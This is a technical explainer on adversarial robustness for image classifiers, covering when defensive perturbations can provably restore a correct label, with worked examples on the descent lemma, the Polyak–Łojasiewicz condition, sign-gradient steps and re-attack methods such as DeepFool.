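# Recovering correct labels from perturbed inputs: local robustness guarantees and when they fail

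## What it means to recover a label from a perturbed input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a machine-learning classifier give the wrong label. Most of the research concerns images, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). Most defences try to train a classifier that an attacker cannot fool with such changes. A smaller group of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a further change to the input, chosen to restore the correct label. Some of these recovery methods come with theorems, whose value depends on what they assume about the classifier near the original input.

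### The classifier and the attack

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one score per class, z₁ to z_m, and assigns the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m))

The cross-entropy loss for a label y is J(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gives to y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is close to one, and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. For example, if a road-sign classifier with three classes gives a picture the scores 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss is then 0.14 for "stop" and 2.14 for "speed limit". The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, which is 2 here.

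The attacker starts from a clean input x with true label y and delivers a perturbed input x' = x + δ. The attack radius ε is the largest allowed size of δ, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an ℓ∞ limit allows the attacker to alter every pixel at once, each by up to ε.

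On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, already worked with this figure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public league table of robust classifiers, adopted it too, alongside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Their reason for such figures is that within them the true label should stay the same. (The two CIFAR-10 limits are far from equivalent. A full shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers of a picture has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.)

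Some limit on the size of the perturbation is necessary. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture a uniform grey, which leaves no label to recover. Whether 8/255 is small enough is less clear than its wide use suggests. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to people and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of them. The study was small, and the attacks targeted a robust network, which tends to produce changes that people can see. Still, the estimate gives a rough upper limit on the accuracy any defender should hope for at this radius.

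*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) stipulates that an adversarial example is meaningful only if the classifier labelled the clean picture correctly. A defence that corrects a wrong label on a clean picture improves the classifier, but this does not count as recovering a label, because no attack caused the error.

### When there is something to recover

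Suppose the classifier labels x correctly. There may be a ball around x in which it gives every point the true label y. This ball is the robust neighbourhood of x, and its radius is the robust radius r. Each clean input has its own r, which can be tiny on an ordinary network. The defence radius ε_d is the largest change the defender may add to x' before classifying it.

If ε ≤ r, every input the attacker can produce lies inside the robust neighbourhood, so the classifier already labels it y and there is nothing to recover. The defender cannot improve the result by perturbing the input again. The label is certain to stay y if ε + ε_d ≤ r, because the two perturbations together cannot move the input out of the neighbourhood. If ε + ε_d > r, the defender may push the input over the decision boundary.

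If ε exceeds r, and r is the largest radius that works, then some change within the attacker's reach produces a wrong label. Say the attacker finds one and spends the whole allowance, so that δ has size exactly ε. Moving x' back along the line towards x by ε − r gives

x' − (ε − r) · δ/ε = x + (r/ε) · δ

which lies at distance r from x, on the edge of the robust neighbourhood, where the label is y again. With ε = 8/255 and r = 5/255, a step of 3/255 is enough. The trouble is that the formula contains δ, and the defender has only x'. On a CIFAR-10 picture that leaves 3,072 unknown numbers. A step of the right length in a bad direction can carry the input further from x, up to a distance of ε + ε_d.

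The defender may be able to reach a correctly labelled point without being able to identify it. When the defender's search radius ε_d equals the attacker's radius ε, the ball the defender can search contains the clean input, but it may also contain points with several other labels. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) sets both radii to 8/255 by default. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) gives the defender's "counterattack" a separate budget.

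In practice the defender knows neither r nor ε, nor even whether anyone has attacked the input. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, show how this limits a defense for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text descriptions. Their method compares an image with noisy copies of itself and shifts the model's internal representation accordingly. Strong attacks needed more noise than weak ones, but accuracy on clean images fell as the noise rose, so no fixed noise level worked well across the whole range.

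### Classifying, certifying, detecting, recovering

Four tasks go under the name of robustness, and claims about one often pass for claims about another.

A classifier is robust at radius ε on an input x if it gives the correct label y to every point within ε of x. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that are still classified correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors.

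Certification proves that the classifier's label stays constant within a stated distance of a given input. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often well below the true value. It does not prove that the label is correct. A mislabelled x' can also be certified, but only for a radius smaller than the attacker's change, because a larger ball would contain x, which the classifier labels differently.

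With detection, a classifier can reject an input instead of labeling it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) defines a detector as robust at x if it labels x correctly and, for every perturbed input within ε of x, either rejects it or gives it the correct label y. Requiring a correct label on the clean input rules out a detector that rejects everything.

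Recovery means outputting y from x' alone, without knowing x, δ or y. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) call this rectification in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, and explain why detection may not be enough with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a tampered stop sign. The car needs to know what the sign originally was. If it detects the tampering and discards the picture, it drives through the junction. If it instead stops at every suspicious sign, it may stop on an open road because of a tampered speed-limit sign.

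Tramèr proved that a detector robust at radius ε can be converted into a classifier robust at radius ε/2, so detecting perturbed inputs is closer in difficulty to recovering their labels than it first appears. Given an input within ε/2 of a clean point x with correct label y, the classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the detector accepts x itself. Any accepted point found this way lies within ε of x, so the detector must label it y. A similar argument converts a robust classifier into a robust detector. Likewise, in coding theory, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

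The search in that proof is a recovery method with a guarantee and a defence radius of ε/2. It can't be run in practice on a deep network, because nobody can search such a ball exhaustively. It is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 had reported results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any then known.

Recovery is also closely related to robust classification, because a classifier together with the step that perturbs its input is itself a classifier. If recovery succeeds for every x' within ε of x, this combined classifier is robust at x in the ordinary sense. The most important attacks are therefore those on the combined classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including the defensive perturbation. Malik and colleagues report average accuracy of about 60% over 12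 datasets at radii from 1/255 to 16/255, but they computed the attacks against the undefended model. Their result is useful evidence about attackers who don't know of the defence, but only weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

### Gradients, on both sides

Attackers and defenders use the same machinery. The gradient ∇J of the loss with respect to the input points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the input along it or against it:

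x_new = x_old − η ∇J(x_old)

This lowers the loss for a suitable step size η, and a plus sign in place of the minus raises it. Under an ℓ∞ limit it is common to use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so that every pixel moves by the same amount. Repeated steps may leave the permitted ball, and projection brings the input back to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, a point v outside it goes to

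x + ε · (v − x)/‖v − x‖

For an ℓ∞ ball, projection just cuts off each coordinate at x_i − ε or x_i + ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, raises the loss for the true label by alternating these two operations, usually from a random start. Adversarial training applies PGD during training: in each round, the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% against a stronger attack, using far more training data and computation. A recovery method could help with the inputs that are still mislabelled under attack.

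PGD searches for the most damaging change within a fixed radius, while other attacks search for the smallest change that alters the label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) draws this distinction, which matters for recovery because the smallest successful change leaves the input just across the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack is of the second kind, and treats the search as an optimisation problem that trades the size of the change against success in altering the label. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it on every image.

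*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a search for the smallest successful change, and an attack that needs no gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases.

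### What the theorems ask of the classifier

Two conditions recur in the theory, and they are easy to confuse. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if its output changes by at most K per unit of change in its input:

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K ‖u − v‖

A loss is smooth with constant L if the same is true of its gradient:

‖∇J(u) − ∇J(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

A Lipschitz bound limits how steep a function can be, and a smoothness bound limits how abruptly its slope can change. The absolute value |t| is Lipschitz with K = 1, but it is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The square t² is smooth with L = 2, but it has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line because it keeps getting steeper. On a bounded region, such as the box of possible pixel values, a smooth function does have a Lipschitz constant, though it may be large, but a Lipschitz function still need not be smooth. *Smoothness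 Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore lists the two as separate assumptions with separate constants.

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and pass positive ones through. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting function is not continuously differentiable. Such a network can have a useful Lipschitz constant even though its loss is not smooth. A Lipschitz bound on the scores can be enough for a certificate, but theorems about gradient steps typically need smoothness because it limits how much the gradient changes between nearby points.

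When the loss J is smooth, gradient steps converge towards a stationary point, where ∇J(x) = 0 and the steps stop. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) uses the standard lemma that, for a non-negative smooth loss and any step size below 2/L, the squared gradient norms over all steps have a finite sum, so the gradients must shrink to zero. The lemma does not concern labels, so the steps may well end in a region where the classifier is wrong. To rule this out, a recovery theorem needs a further assumption, such as a robust neighbourhood that the steps can reach.

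### Which way to push

Recovery methods differ in the direction of the defensive perturbation. Morimoto and colleagues push the input away from its assigned label until the label changes. They can do this because they apply the step only to inputs that a detector has already flagged. Wu and colleagues raise the loss for all classes at once, without relying on any label or assuming that the input has been flagged, because they expect the false label to weaken before the true one. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* also uses no label, and moves the image so that its internal representation ends up far from where it started. Other defenders push the input further toward the label it already has.

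The rival view is that the guarantee belongs in the classifier. Croce and Hein describe provable defences as a separate line of work, and in 2020 judged them not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Most of the recovery methods just described were not even eligible for RobustBench at its launch, because it excluded any classifier that runs an optimisation loop when it receives an input. Croce and colleagues explained that uncertified defences of this sort often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust.

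## The general guarantee: a robust neighbourhood, a smooth loss and small steps

If the defender knew the true label y, they could take gradient steps that lower the loss J(x, y). These steps raise the probability of y, and once the loss is low enough the classifier must output y. The strongest general argument for recovery rests on counting the steps this takes. It is a synthesis of standard results about gradient descent and one fact about cross-entropy, not a published theorem about a particular defence. In practice the defender does not know y, so the argument is useful only if they can find a direction close enough to the one they would compute with y.

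In a one-dimensional example, the input is a single number z, and the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 4z. The classifier therefore labels z "positive" when it is above zero and "negative" when it is below. One clean input is a positive example at z = 1, and another is a negative example at z = −2. The attacker may move either by up to ε = 1.2.

The positive input has a robust radius of 1, which is less than ε. The attacker can push it to −0.2, where the classifier outputs "negative". The negative input has a robust radius of 2, so no permitted attack on it succeeds. The attacker can push it only as far as −0.8.

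The cross-entropy losses for the two labels are

J₊(z) = log(1 + e^(−4z)) and J₋(z) = log(1 + e^(4z))

If p is the probability of "positive", the two losses have slopes −4(1 − p) and 4p. Both have second derivative 16p(1 − p), which is at most 4. So both losses are smooth with L = 4, and the step size 1/L is 0.25.

### What a single step achieves

Take two points u and v, and move from u to v in a straight line. The change in the loss is the slope added up along the way:

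J(v) − J(u) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇J(u + s(v − u)), v − u⟩ ds

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product. If the gradient kept its starting value, the change would be ⟨∇J(u), v − u⟩. After a fraction s of the journey, smoothness allows the gradient to have changed by at most Ls‖v − u‖. The error is therefore at most the integral of Ls‖v − u‖² from 0 to 1, which is (L/2)‖v − u‖². This gives

J(v) ≤ J(u) + ⟨∇J(u), v − u⟩ + (L/2)‖v − u‖²

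This inequality is the descent lemma, and *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves it in the same way. For a gradient step, v = u − η∇J(u), and the inequality becomes

J(v) ≤ J(u) − η(1 − Lη/2) ‖∇J(u)‖²

The factor η(1 − Lη/2) is largest at η = 1/L. With that step size the loss falls by at least ‖∇J(u)‖²/(2L).

At −0.2, the loss for the true label, "positive", is 1.17 and its gradient is −2.76. The lemma guarantees that the loss will drop by at least 0.95. The step leads to −0.2 + 0.25 × 2.76, or about 0.49, where the loss is 0.13. The loss therefore drops by 1.04, and the classifier outputs "positive" again.

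The factor is positive only for η below 2/L, and the loss (L/2)t² shows that this limit is necessary. Its gradient is Lt, so one step multiplies t by 1 − ηL. At η = 1/L, the step lands exactly on the minimum. At η = 2/L, gradient descent alternates between t and −t for ever, and with a larger η, each step moves it further from the minimum. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) gives 2/L as the largest step size at which gradient descent converges on convex smooth functions, but at that step size it does not converge on this loss.

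A large step does no harm in the one-dimensional example, because the loss for "positive" keeps falling as z grows. But when images have ten possible labels, a large step can overshoot the correct region and land in a third class.

The constant L has to hold only where the step goes. *Non-Uniform Smoothness for Gradient Descent* (2023) proves a descent lemma with a constant that depends on the current point and a radius around it. In the example, the second derivative is at most 1.68 left of −0.5, so 0.25 is smaller than necessary for a step that stays in that region. This helps with a recovery theorem because the defender needs a bound only near x', not over the whole space of images.

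### What many steps achieve

Write x₀ = x' for the perturbed input and x₁, x₂ and so on for the points that follow. Adding up the guaranteed drops over T steps gives

η(1 − Lη/2) · (‖∇J(x₀)‖² + … + ‖∇J(x_{T−1})‖²) ≤ J(x₀) − J(x_T) ≤ J(x₀)

The last inequality holds because cross-entropy is never negative. The smallest of the T squared gradient norms can't exceed their average, so it is at most 2L·J(x₀)/T when η = 1/L.

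With a starting point of −0.2, L = 4 and an initial loss of 1.17, the bound after 100 steps is 0.094 on the squared gradient, or about 0.31 on the gradient's magnitude.

For a general smooth loss, one can prove little beyond this bound. *Convergence Analysis of a Momentum Algorithm with Adaptive Step Size* (2019), which credits the bound to a 2004 book by Yurii Nesterov, points out that without convexity nothing follows about how fast the loss or the points converge. The bound also covers only the best step so far, which may not be the latest, and a small gradient does not guarantee a correct label.

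### From a low loss to the right label

If the cross-entropy loss J(x, y) is below log 2, about 0.693, then p_y is above one half. All the other classes together have less than one half, so y must have the highest score. The converse holds with two classes but not with more, because a classifier can then give y a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.92, and still rank it first.

Now suppose that in some region around x' the true-label loss is smooth with constant L, and that its gradient norm is at least g wherever the loss is log 2 or more. While the steps stay in the region and the loss has not yet dropped below log 2, each step of size 1/L lowers it by at least g²/(2L). The number of steps needed is then at most about

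2L · (J(x', y) − log 2) / g²

rounded up to a whole number.

The same inequality limits how far the input moves. A step of size 1/L has length ‖∇J‖/L and lowers the loss by at least half that length times the gradient norm, and so by at least half that length times g. The loss can't go below zero, so the path to a correct label is no longer than 2J(x', y)/g. If the bounds on L and g hold throughout a ball of that radius around x', the input can't leave the ball before it reaches a correct label, so a defence radius of that size is enough.

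In the example, the slope of J₊ has magnitude at least 2 everywhere left of zero, so g = 2. The step count is 8 × (1.17 − 0.69)/4 = 0.96, so one step is enough. The bound on the path length is 1.17, and the actual step is 0.69 long. A defender with a radius of 0.1 would fail because projection would stop the input at −0.1, where the gradient is still steep and the label is still wrong.

When the margin is linear, the number of steps does not depend on its steepness. If the difference between two scores has slope G, then L = G²/4 and g = G/2, so G cancels and the formula gives 2(J(x', y) − log 2) steps. The count then depends on how confident the classifier is in its mistake. At a wrong margin of 10, the formula gives 19 steps, but three are enough because each step shifts a wrong margin by between 2 and 4.

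### What the robust neighbourhood contributes

The robust neighbourhood ensures that correctly labelled points exist within a known distance of x', but that proof does not use it. The lower bound on the gradient ensures that the steps reach such a point.

The clean input x is a good target within distance ε of x'. The loss falls from J(x', y) to J(x, y) along the line between them, so the gradient norm must be at least (J(x', y) − J(x, y))/ε somewhere on that line. In the example, this bound is 0.96. But the gradient may be smaller at x', where the defender starts.

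A small change to the example shows what can go wrong. Replace the margin 4z with

m(z) = 3.5 · max(0, z + 0.1)² − 0.035

This margin is flat for z below −0.1 and then curves upward. Squaring the ReLU removes the corner that a plain ReLU would have there. The margin still crosses zero at z = 0, so the classifier gives every input the same label as before. Both clean inputs are still classified correctly, their robust radii are still 1 and 2, and the loss for "positive" is still smooth with L = 4.

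At −0.2, however, the gradient is now zero, so a defender who follows the true-label loss downhill never moves. The loss there is 0.711, just above log 2. The bound on the smallest gradient holds trivially, since the gradient is zero from the start. From −0.09, just to the right of the flat stretch, four steps restore the label.

So recovery can fail even when the classifier has a robust neighbourhood, the loss is smooth, the step size is suitable and the defender knows the true label. Any theorem that guarantees recovery must include a further condition on the slope or shape of the loss, even if that condition is not prominent in its statement.

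Convexity would be one such condition, and it gives the clean input a real part in the proof. If J is convex on a region that holds x and all the steps, the loss at x is at least J(x_k) + ⟨∇J(x_k), x − x_k⟩. Combining this with the guaranteed drop for η = 1/L gives

J(x_{k+1}) ≤ J(x) + (L/2)(‖x_k − x‖² − ‖x_{k+1} − x‖²)

Summing over T steps cancels all but the first and last distances. Since the loss never rises, J(x_T) is at most J(x) + Lε²/(2T). The label is correct once T exceeds Lε²/(2(log 2 − J(x, y))), which is five steps in the linear example. The number of steps needed now depends on the attack radius and the classifier's confidence on the clean input. But this argument relies on the loss being convex in the input. The loss of a deep network is not in general convex, and the loss with the plateau is not convex either.

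A small gradient does not determine the label, but researchers have also used the smallest-gradient bound as if it did. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) restate the bound for an attacker who climbs the true-label loss. They argue that their defence makes a classifier more robust because the attacker then needs more steps to reach a given small gradient. However, the attacker needs only a wrong label, and can get one without reaching a small gradient. In the linear example, an attacker who climbs the loss for "positive" crosses the boundary where the gradient is 2, and the gradient keeps growing from there. The attack succeeds even though the loss has no stationary point.

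### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

One well-known condition rules out plateaus without requiring convexity. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½ ‖∇J(x)‖² ≥ μ (J(x) − J*)

where J* is the lowest value of the loss. When the gradient is zero, the right-hand side must be zero as well, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give the function x² + 3 sin²(x) as an example. It is not convex, but it satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32.

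Putting the condition into the descent lemma with η = 1/L gives

J(x_{k+1}) − J* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(J(x_k) − J*)

The gap to the minimum shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. For cross-entropy, J* is zero, so the condition implies that the gradient norm is at least √(2μ log 2) wherever the loss is log 2 or more. This bound is the g in the recovery argument. The step count also improves to about (L/μ) · log(J(x', y)/log 2), which grows with the logarithm of the initial loss instead of in proportion to it.

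Cross-entropy satisfies the condition only locally, even when the margin is linear. Far to the right in the example, J₊ is roughly e^(−4z) while its squared gradient is roughly 16e^(−8z), which vanishes much faster. Far to the left, the loss grows without limit while the gradient levels off at 4. No single μ therefore works arbitrarily far out in either direction. Some μ works on any bounded stretch, but its value depends heavily on the stretch. It is about 2.9 from −0.2 to 0 and about 0.14 from −0.2 to 1. Karimi and colleagues likewise find that the condition holds for logistic regression on any closed and bounded set.

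Neither failure prevents recovery in this example, because the label is already correct on the far right and the gradient is steepest on the far left. A defender needs the condition only between x' and the point where the loss drops below log 2. The PL argument with μ = 2.9 again guarantees recovery in one step, whereas requiring the condition all the way to the clean input would raise the number of steps in the guarantee to 15.

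The harmful kind of failure is a real possibility for deep networks. Karimi and colleagues note that the training loss of typical deep feed-forward networks, as a function of the weights, has stationary points that are not optimal. This does not show whether the loss as a function of the input has such points too, so a defender would have to check its slope near the inputs that matter.

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, make a comparable assumption for ReLU networks, using diminishing steps. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, and its outputs before the softmax are linear on each piece. They assume that the score gap their method lowers has a nonzero gradient on every piece, and expect this to hold for almost any network trained in the ordinary way. Because there are finitely many pieces,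 the smallest gradient norm is then above zero. It may still be tiny, and for fixed L the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to 1/g². If g were 0.01 instead of 2, that number would be 40,000 times as large.

### Networks that are steep and nearly linear

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves the slope condition for one family of networks, those with one hidden layer and random weights, although the paper is about attacks. The label is the sign of a single output f(x), and the inputs have length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With high probability the output and its gradient norm are both of order one, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.

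Their central inequality closely resembles the descent lemma. Suppose a gradient step would change the output by an amount a if the gradient stayed constant. The actual change then differs from a by at most |a| times the largest relative change of the gradient along the step. On these networks that error is small, so a single step of roughly unit length flips the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for smooth activations, and for ReLU networks whose hidden layer is somewhat wider than the input. In both cases the width must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a broader class of activations.

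With two classes, flipping a wrong label restores the right one, so the same gradient step that lets an attacker change the label of a clean input lets a defender correct the label of a perturbed one. This is the best case for recovery that the general theory offers. However, the steep slope that brings the input back in one step also places the decision boundary about one unit away from a typical clean input. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the input itself is about 55 units long. The networks on which gradient steps provably restore labels therefore have small robust radii, so a defender can expect to need those steps often.

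Trained networks may not behave this way. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make a network resist one-step attacks while multi-step attacks still succeed. On such a network, the gradient must change substantially along the attack's path, so the one-step argument no longer applies.

### Why sign steps need a different constant

The counts so far apply to steps along the gradient itself, but defenders under an ℓ∞ limit mostly take steps along its sign. Alfarra and colleagues, for example, analyse a single gradient step in their white-box proof but take sign steps in their experiments.

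A sign step moves each of the d input numbers by α, so its ℓ2 length is α√d. In the descent lemma, the linear term becomes −α‖∇J‖₁, where ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The error term becomes dLα²/2, so dL replaces L, an increase of 3,072 times on CIFAR-10.

The worst case need not occur. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, define the constant that fits these steps, L∞, by

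‖∇J(u) − ∇J(v)‖₁ ≤ L∞ ‖u − v‖∞

and show that L ≤ L∞ ≤ dL for the tightest constants. If the defender scales the sign step by ‖∇J‖₁/L∞, the loss falls by at least ‖∇J‖₁²/(2L∞).

The larger norm can offset the larger constant, because ‖∇J‖₁² lies between ‖∇J‖² and d‖∇J‖². If all pixels have gradients of similar size, it makes up for even the worst constant. If nearly all the gradient is in a few pixels and L∞ is close to dL, the guaranteed progress per step can be thousands of times smaller. Balles and colleagues find that sign steps do well when the matrix of second derivatives is concentrated near its diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is far above the average. The evidence they cite for both properties comes from training losses, where the variables are weights, not pixels.

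Practical sign steps usually omit the scaling and have a fixed length α. Such a step is guaranteed to lower the loss only while ‖∇J‖₁ is above L∞α/2. Near a minimum, this norm falls below that threshold, and the input jumps back and forth across the minimum. Balles and colleagues note that only the scaled version converges with a constant step size.

This limitation is acceptable to a defender, because recovery only requires the loss to fall below log 2, not to reach a minimum. If ‖∇J‖₁ is at least g₁ wherever the loss is at least log 2, sign steps of length g₁/L∞ bring the loss below log 2 in about 2L∞(J(x', y) − log 2)/g₁² steps. This is the earlier formula with both constants measured in the norms that suit sign steps.

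### Without the true label

Without y, the defender must choose some other direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the steepest way down the true-label loss, so that c = 1 is perfect agreement and c = 0 a right angle. By the descent lemma, a step of length s lowers the loss by at least

c · s · ‖∇J‖ − Ls²/2

The best length is c‖∇J‖/L, and the guaranteed drop is then c²‖∇J‖²/(2L). If the cosine is at least c at every step, the count becomes

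2L · (J(x', y) − log 2) / (c²g²)

A cosine of 0.1 therefore requires a hundred times as many steps, each a tenth as long for the same gradient. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.018 in absolute value. Even if the sign were always right, random directions would require about 3,000 times as many steps as the true gradient.

The defender does not know c either, which makes the step size harder to choose. The lemma guarantees a drop only when η is below 2c/L, so a defender with a poor direction has to take small steps. For a step the same length as an ordinary gradient step of size 1/L, c must be above one half. If the direction has a negative cosine, there is no guarantee at any step size.

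With two classes, the gradients of the two losses lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. Climbing the loss for the assigned label therefore moves the input in exactly the right direction (c = 1) when that label is wrong, and in exactly the wrong direction (c = −1) when it is right. The alignment thus depends on whether the assigned label is correct, which is what the defender is trying to find out. With more classes, the two directions are no longer exact opposites, and lowering the score of the assigned label may benefit a third class as much as the true one.

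The linear example shows how the choices play out, with η = 0.25 throughout:

| Start | True label | Defender's step | End | Label at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | positive | one step down the true-label loss | 0.49 | positive, correct |
| −0.2 | positive | one step up the assigned-label loss | 0.11 | positive, correct |
| −0.2 | positive | one step down the assigned-label loss | −0.51 | negative, wrong |
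| −0.8 | negative | one step up the assigned-label loss | −0.76 | negative, correct |
| −0.8 | negative | steps up the assigned-label loss until the label flips | 0.06 | positive, wrong |

An input starting at −0.2 is assigned the label "negative". A step that increases the loss for that label moves the input in the right direction and still crosses the boundary, although the step is only 0.31 long instead of 0.69. It is shorter because the gradient is proportional to the probability of the other label, "positive", which the classifier puts at 31%. A step that decreases the same loss raises the true-label loss from 1.17 to 2.16, and further steps raise it more.

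The input at −0.8 is also labelled "negative", this time correctly. The classifier is more confident here, so one upward step moves the input by only 0.04 and does not change the label. Morimoto and colleagues' rule is to continue until the label flips. It would stop after one step from −0.2 with the correct label, but from −0.8 it would take eight steps and replace a correct label with a wrong one. The rule depends on the attack having succeeded, and at −0.8 the attack failed. A detector that responds to signs of tampering, whatever the label, could well flag this input.

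A single upward step gets both of these inputs right but fails on others. With η = 0.25, it flips the predicted label of every input within about 0.26 of the boundary, on either side. If the attacker moves the positive input only as far as 0.1, the classifier still labels it positive, but the upward step then moves it to −0.30, which makes the classifier label it negative. An attacker who expected the step would therefore stop at 0.1.

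The perturbed inputs still determine the label, so the attack erasing it does not explain any of this. Perturbed positives never go below −0.2 and perturbed negatives never go above −0.8, so a classifier with its boundary at −0.5 would label all of them correctly without a recovery step.

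## Pushing the input away from the label it was given

An attacker who looks for the smallest successful change leaves x' just past a decision boundary, while a clean input usually lies further from one. If the defender attacks x' again to push it away from its assigned label, a very small change should be enough to move it back across the boundary.

Researchers first used this idea to detect attacks. Rottmann and colleagues trace it to Worzyk and Kramer, who in 2018 attacked each incoming input and measured how far it moved before its label changed. Zhou and colleagues later reinvented the method, measuring the change in the classifier's output probabilities instead. *Attack as Defense* (2021) detects attacks by how much time or how many iterations the second attack takes. Morimoto and colleagues go beyond detection and output the label on the other side of the boundary.

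### Three ways to attack again

Call the assigned label a. Morimoto and colleagues tried three standard attacks for pushing the input away from it.

The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once, at x', and moves every pixel by the same amount s:

x' + s · sign(∇J(x', a))

It raises s from zero in increments of 0.001 and stops when the label changes. The basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each step, takes up to ten steps of 0.05 per pixel, and keeps the result within 0.3 of x'.

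DeepFool works with the scores instead of the loss. For every other class k, it treats the gap m_k = z_a − z_k as linear near the current input, which puts the boundary with class k at a distance of m_k/‖∇m_k‖. It picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves the input by −m_k∇m_k/‖∇m_k‖², which would reduce the gap to exactly zero if it were linear. It repeats this until the label changes.

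### Why the next label should be the true one

The informal argument of Morimoto and colleagues assumes an ideal attacker who has found the smallest successful change δ*. The point x + δ* is then barely past the decision boundary, so moving it by −μδ*, with μ just above zero, restores the correct label y. The defender does not know δ*, but can compute its direction if only the assigned label a and the correct label y have high scores at x' and the model is linear there. Increasing the loss for a then moves the input along −δ*.

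Writing out the gradient shows what these assumptions contribute. If p_k is the probability of class k, then

∇J(x', a) = −Σ p_k ∇m_k, summed over all k other than a.

Each term narrows the gap between a and one rival class, weighted by that rival's probability. If nearly all the probability outside a is on y, the sum reduces to −p_y∇m_y, which points straight at the boundary between a and y. If m_y is also linear, the smallest ℓ2 attack crossed that boundary at a right angle, so the re-attack moves the input back along the same line.

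With two classes and a linear gap, the re-attack would work from any distance, because y is the only other label it can reach. On a real network, distance matters because the linear approximation is accurate only over short distances.

Even then, DeepFool may output a different class when y is the runner-up. Suppose a leads y by 0.2 and a third class by 0.5, and these gaps have slopes of 2 and 10. The boundary with y is 0.1 away, but the boundary with the third class is 0.05 away, so DeepFool outputs the third class.

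### How often it works

For each combination of three image datasets and seven attacks, Morimoto and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and JSMA, which greedily changes the most influential pixels.

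The remaining two attacks use no gradients. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time, using the classifier's scores. HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's labels and moves step by step from a misclassified point back towards the clean image.

This selection leaves out clean pictures and failed attacks, whose correct labels the re-attack would replace with wrong ones.

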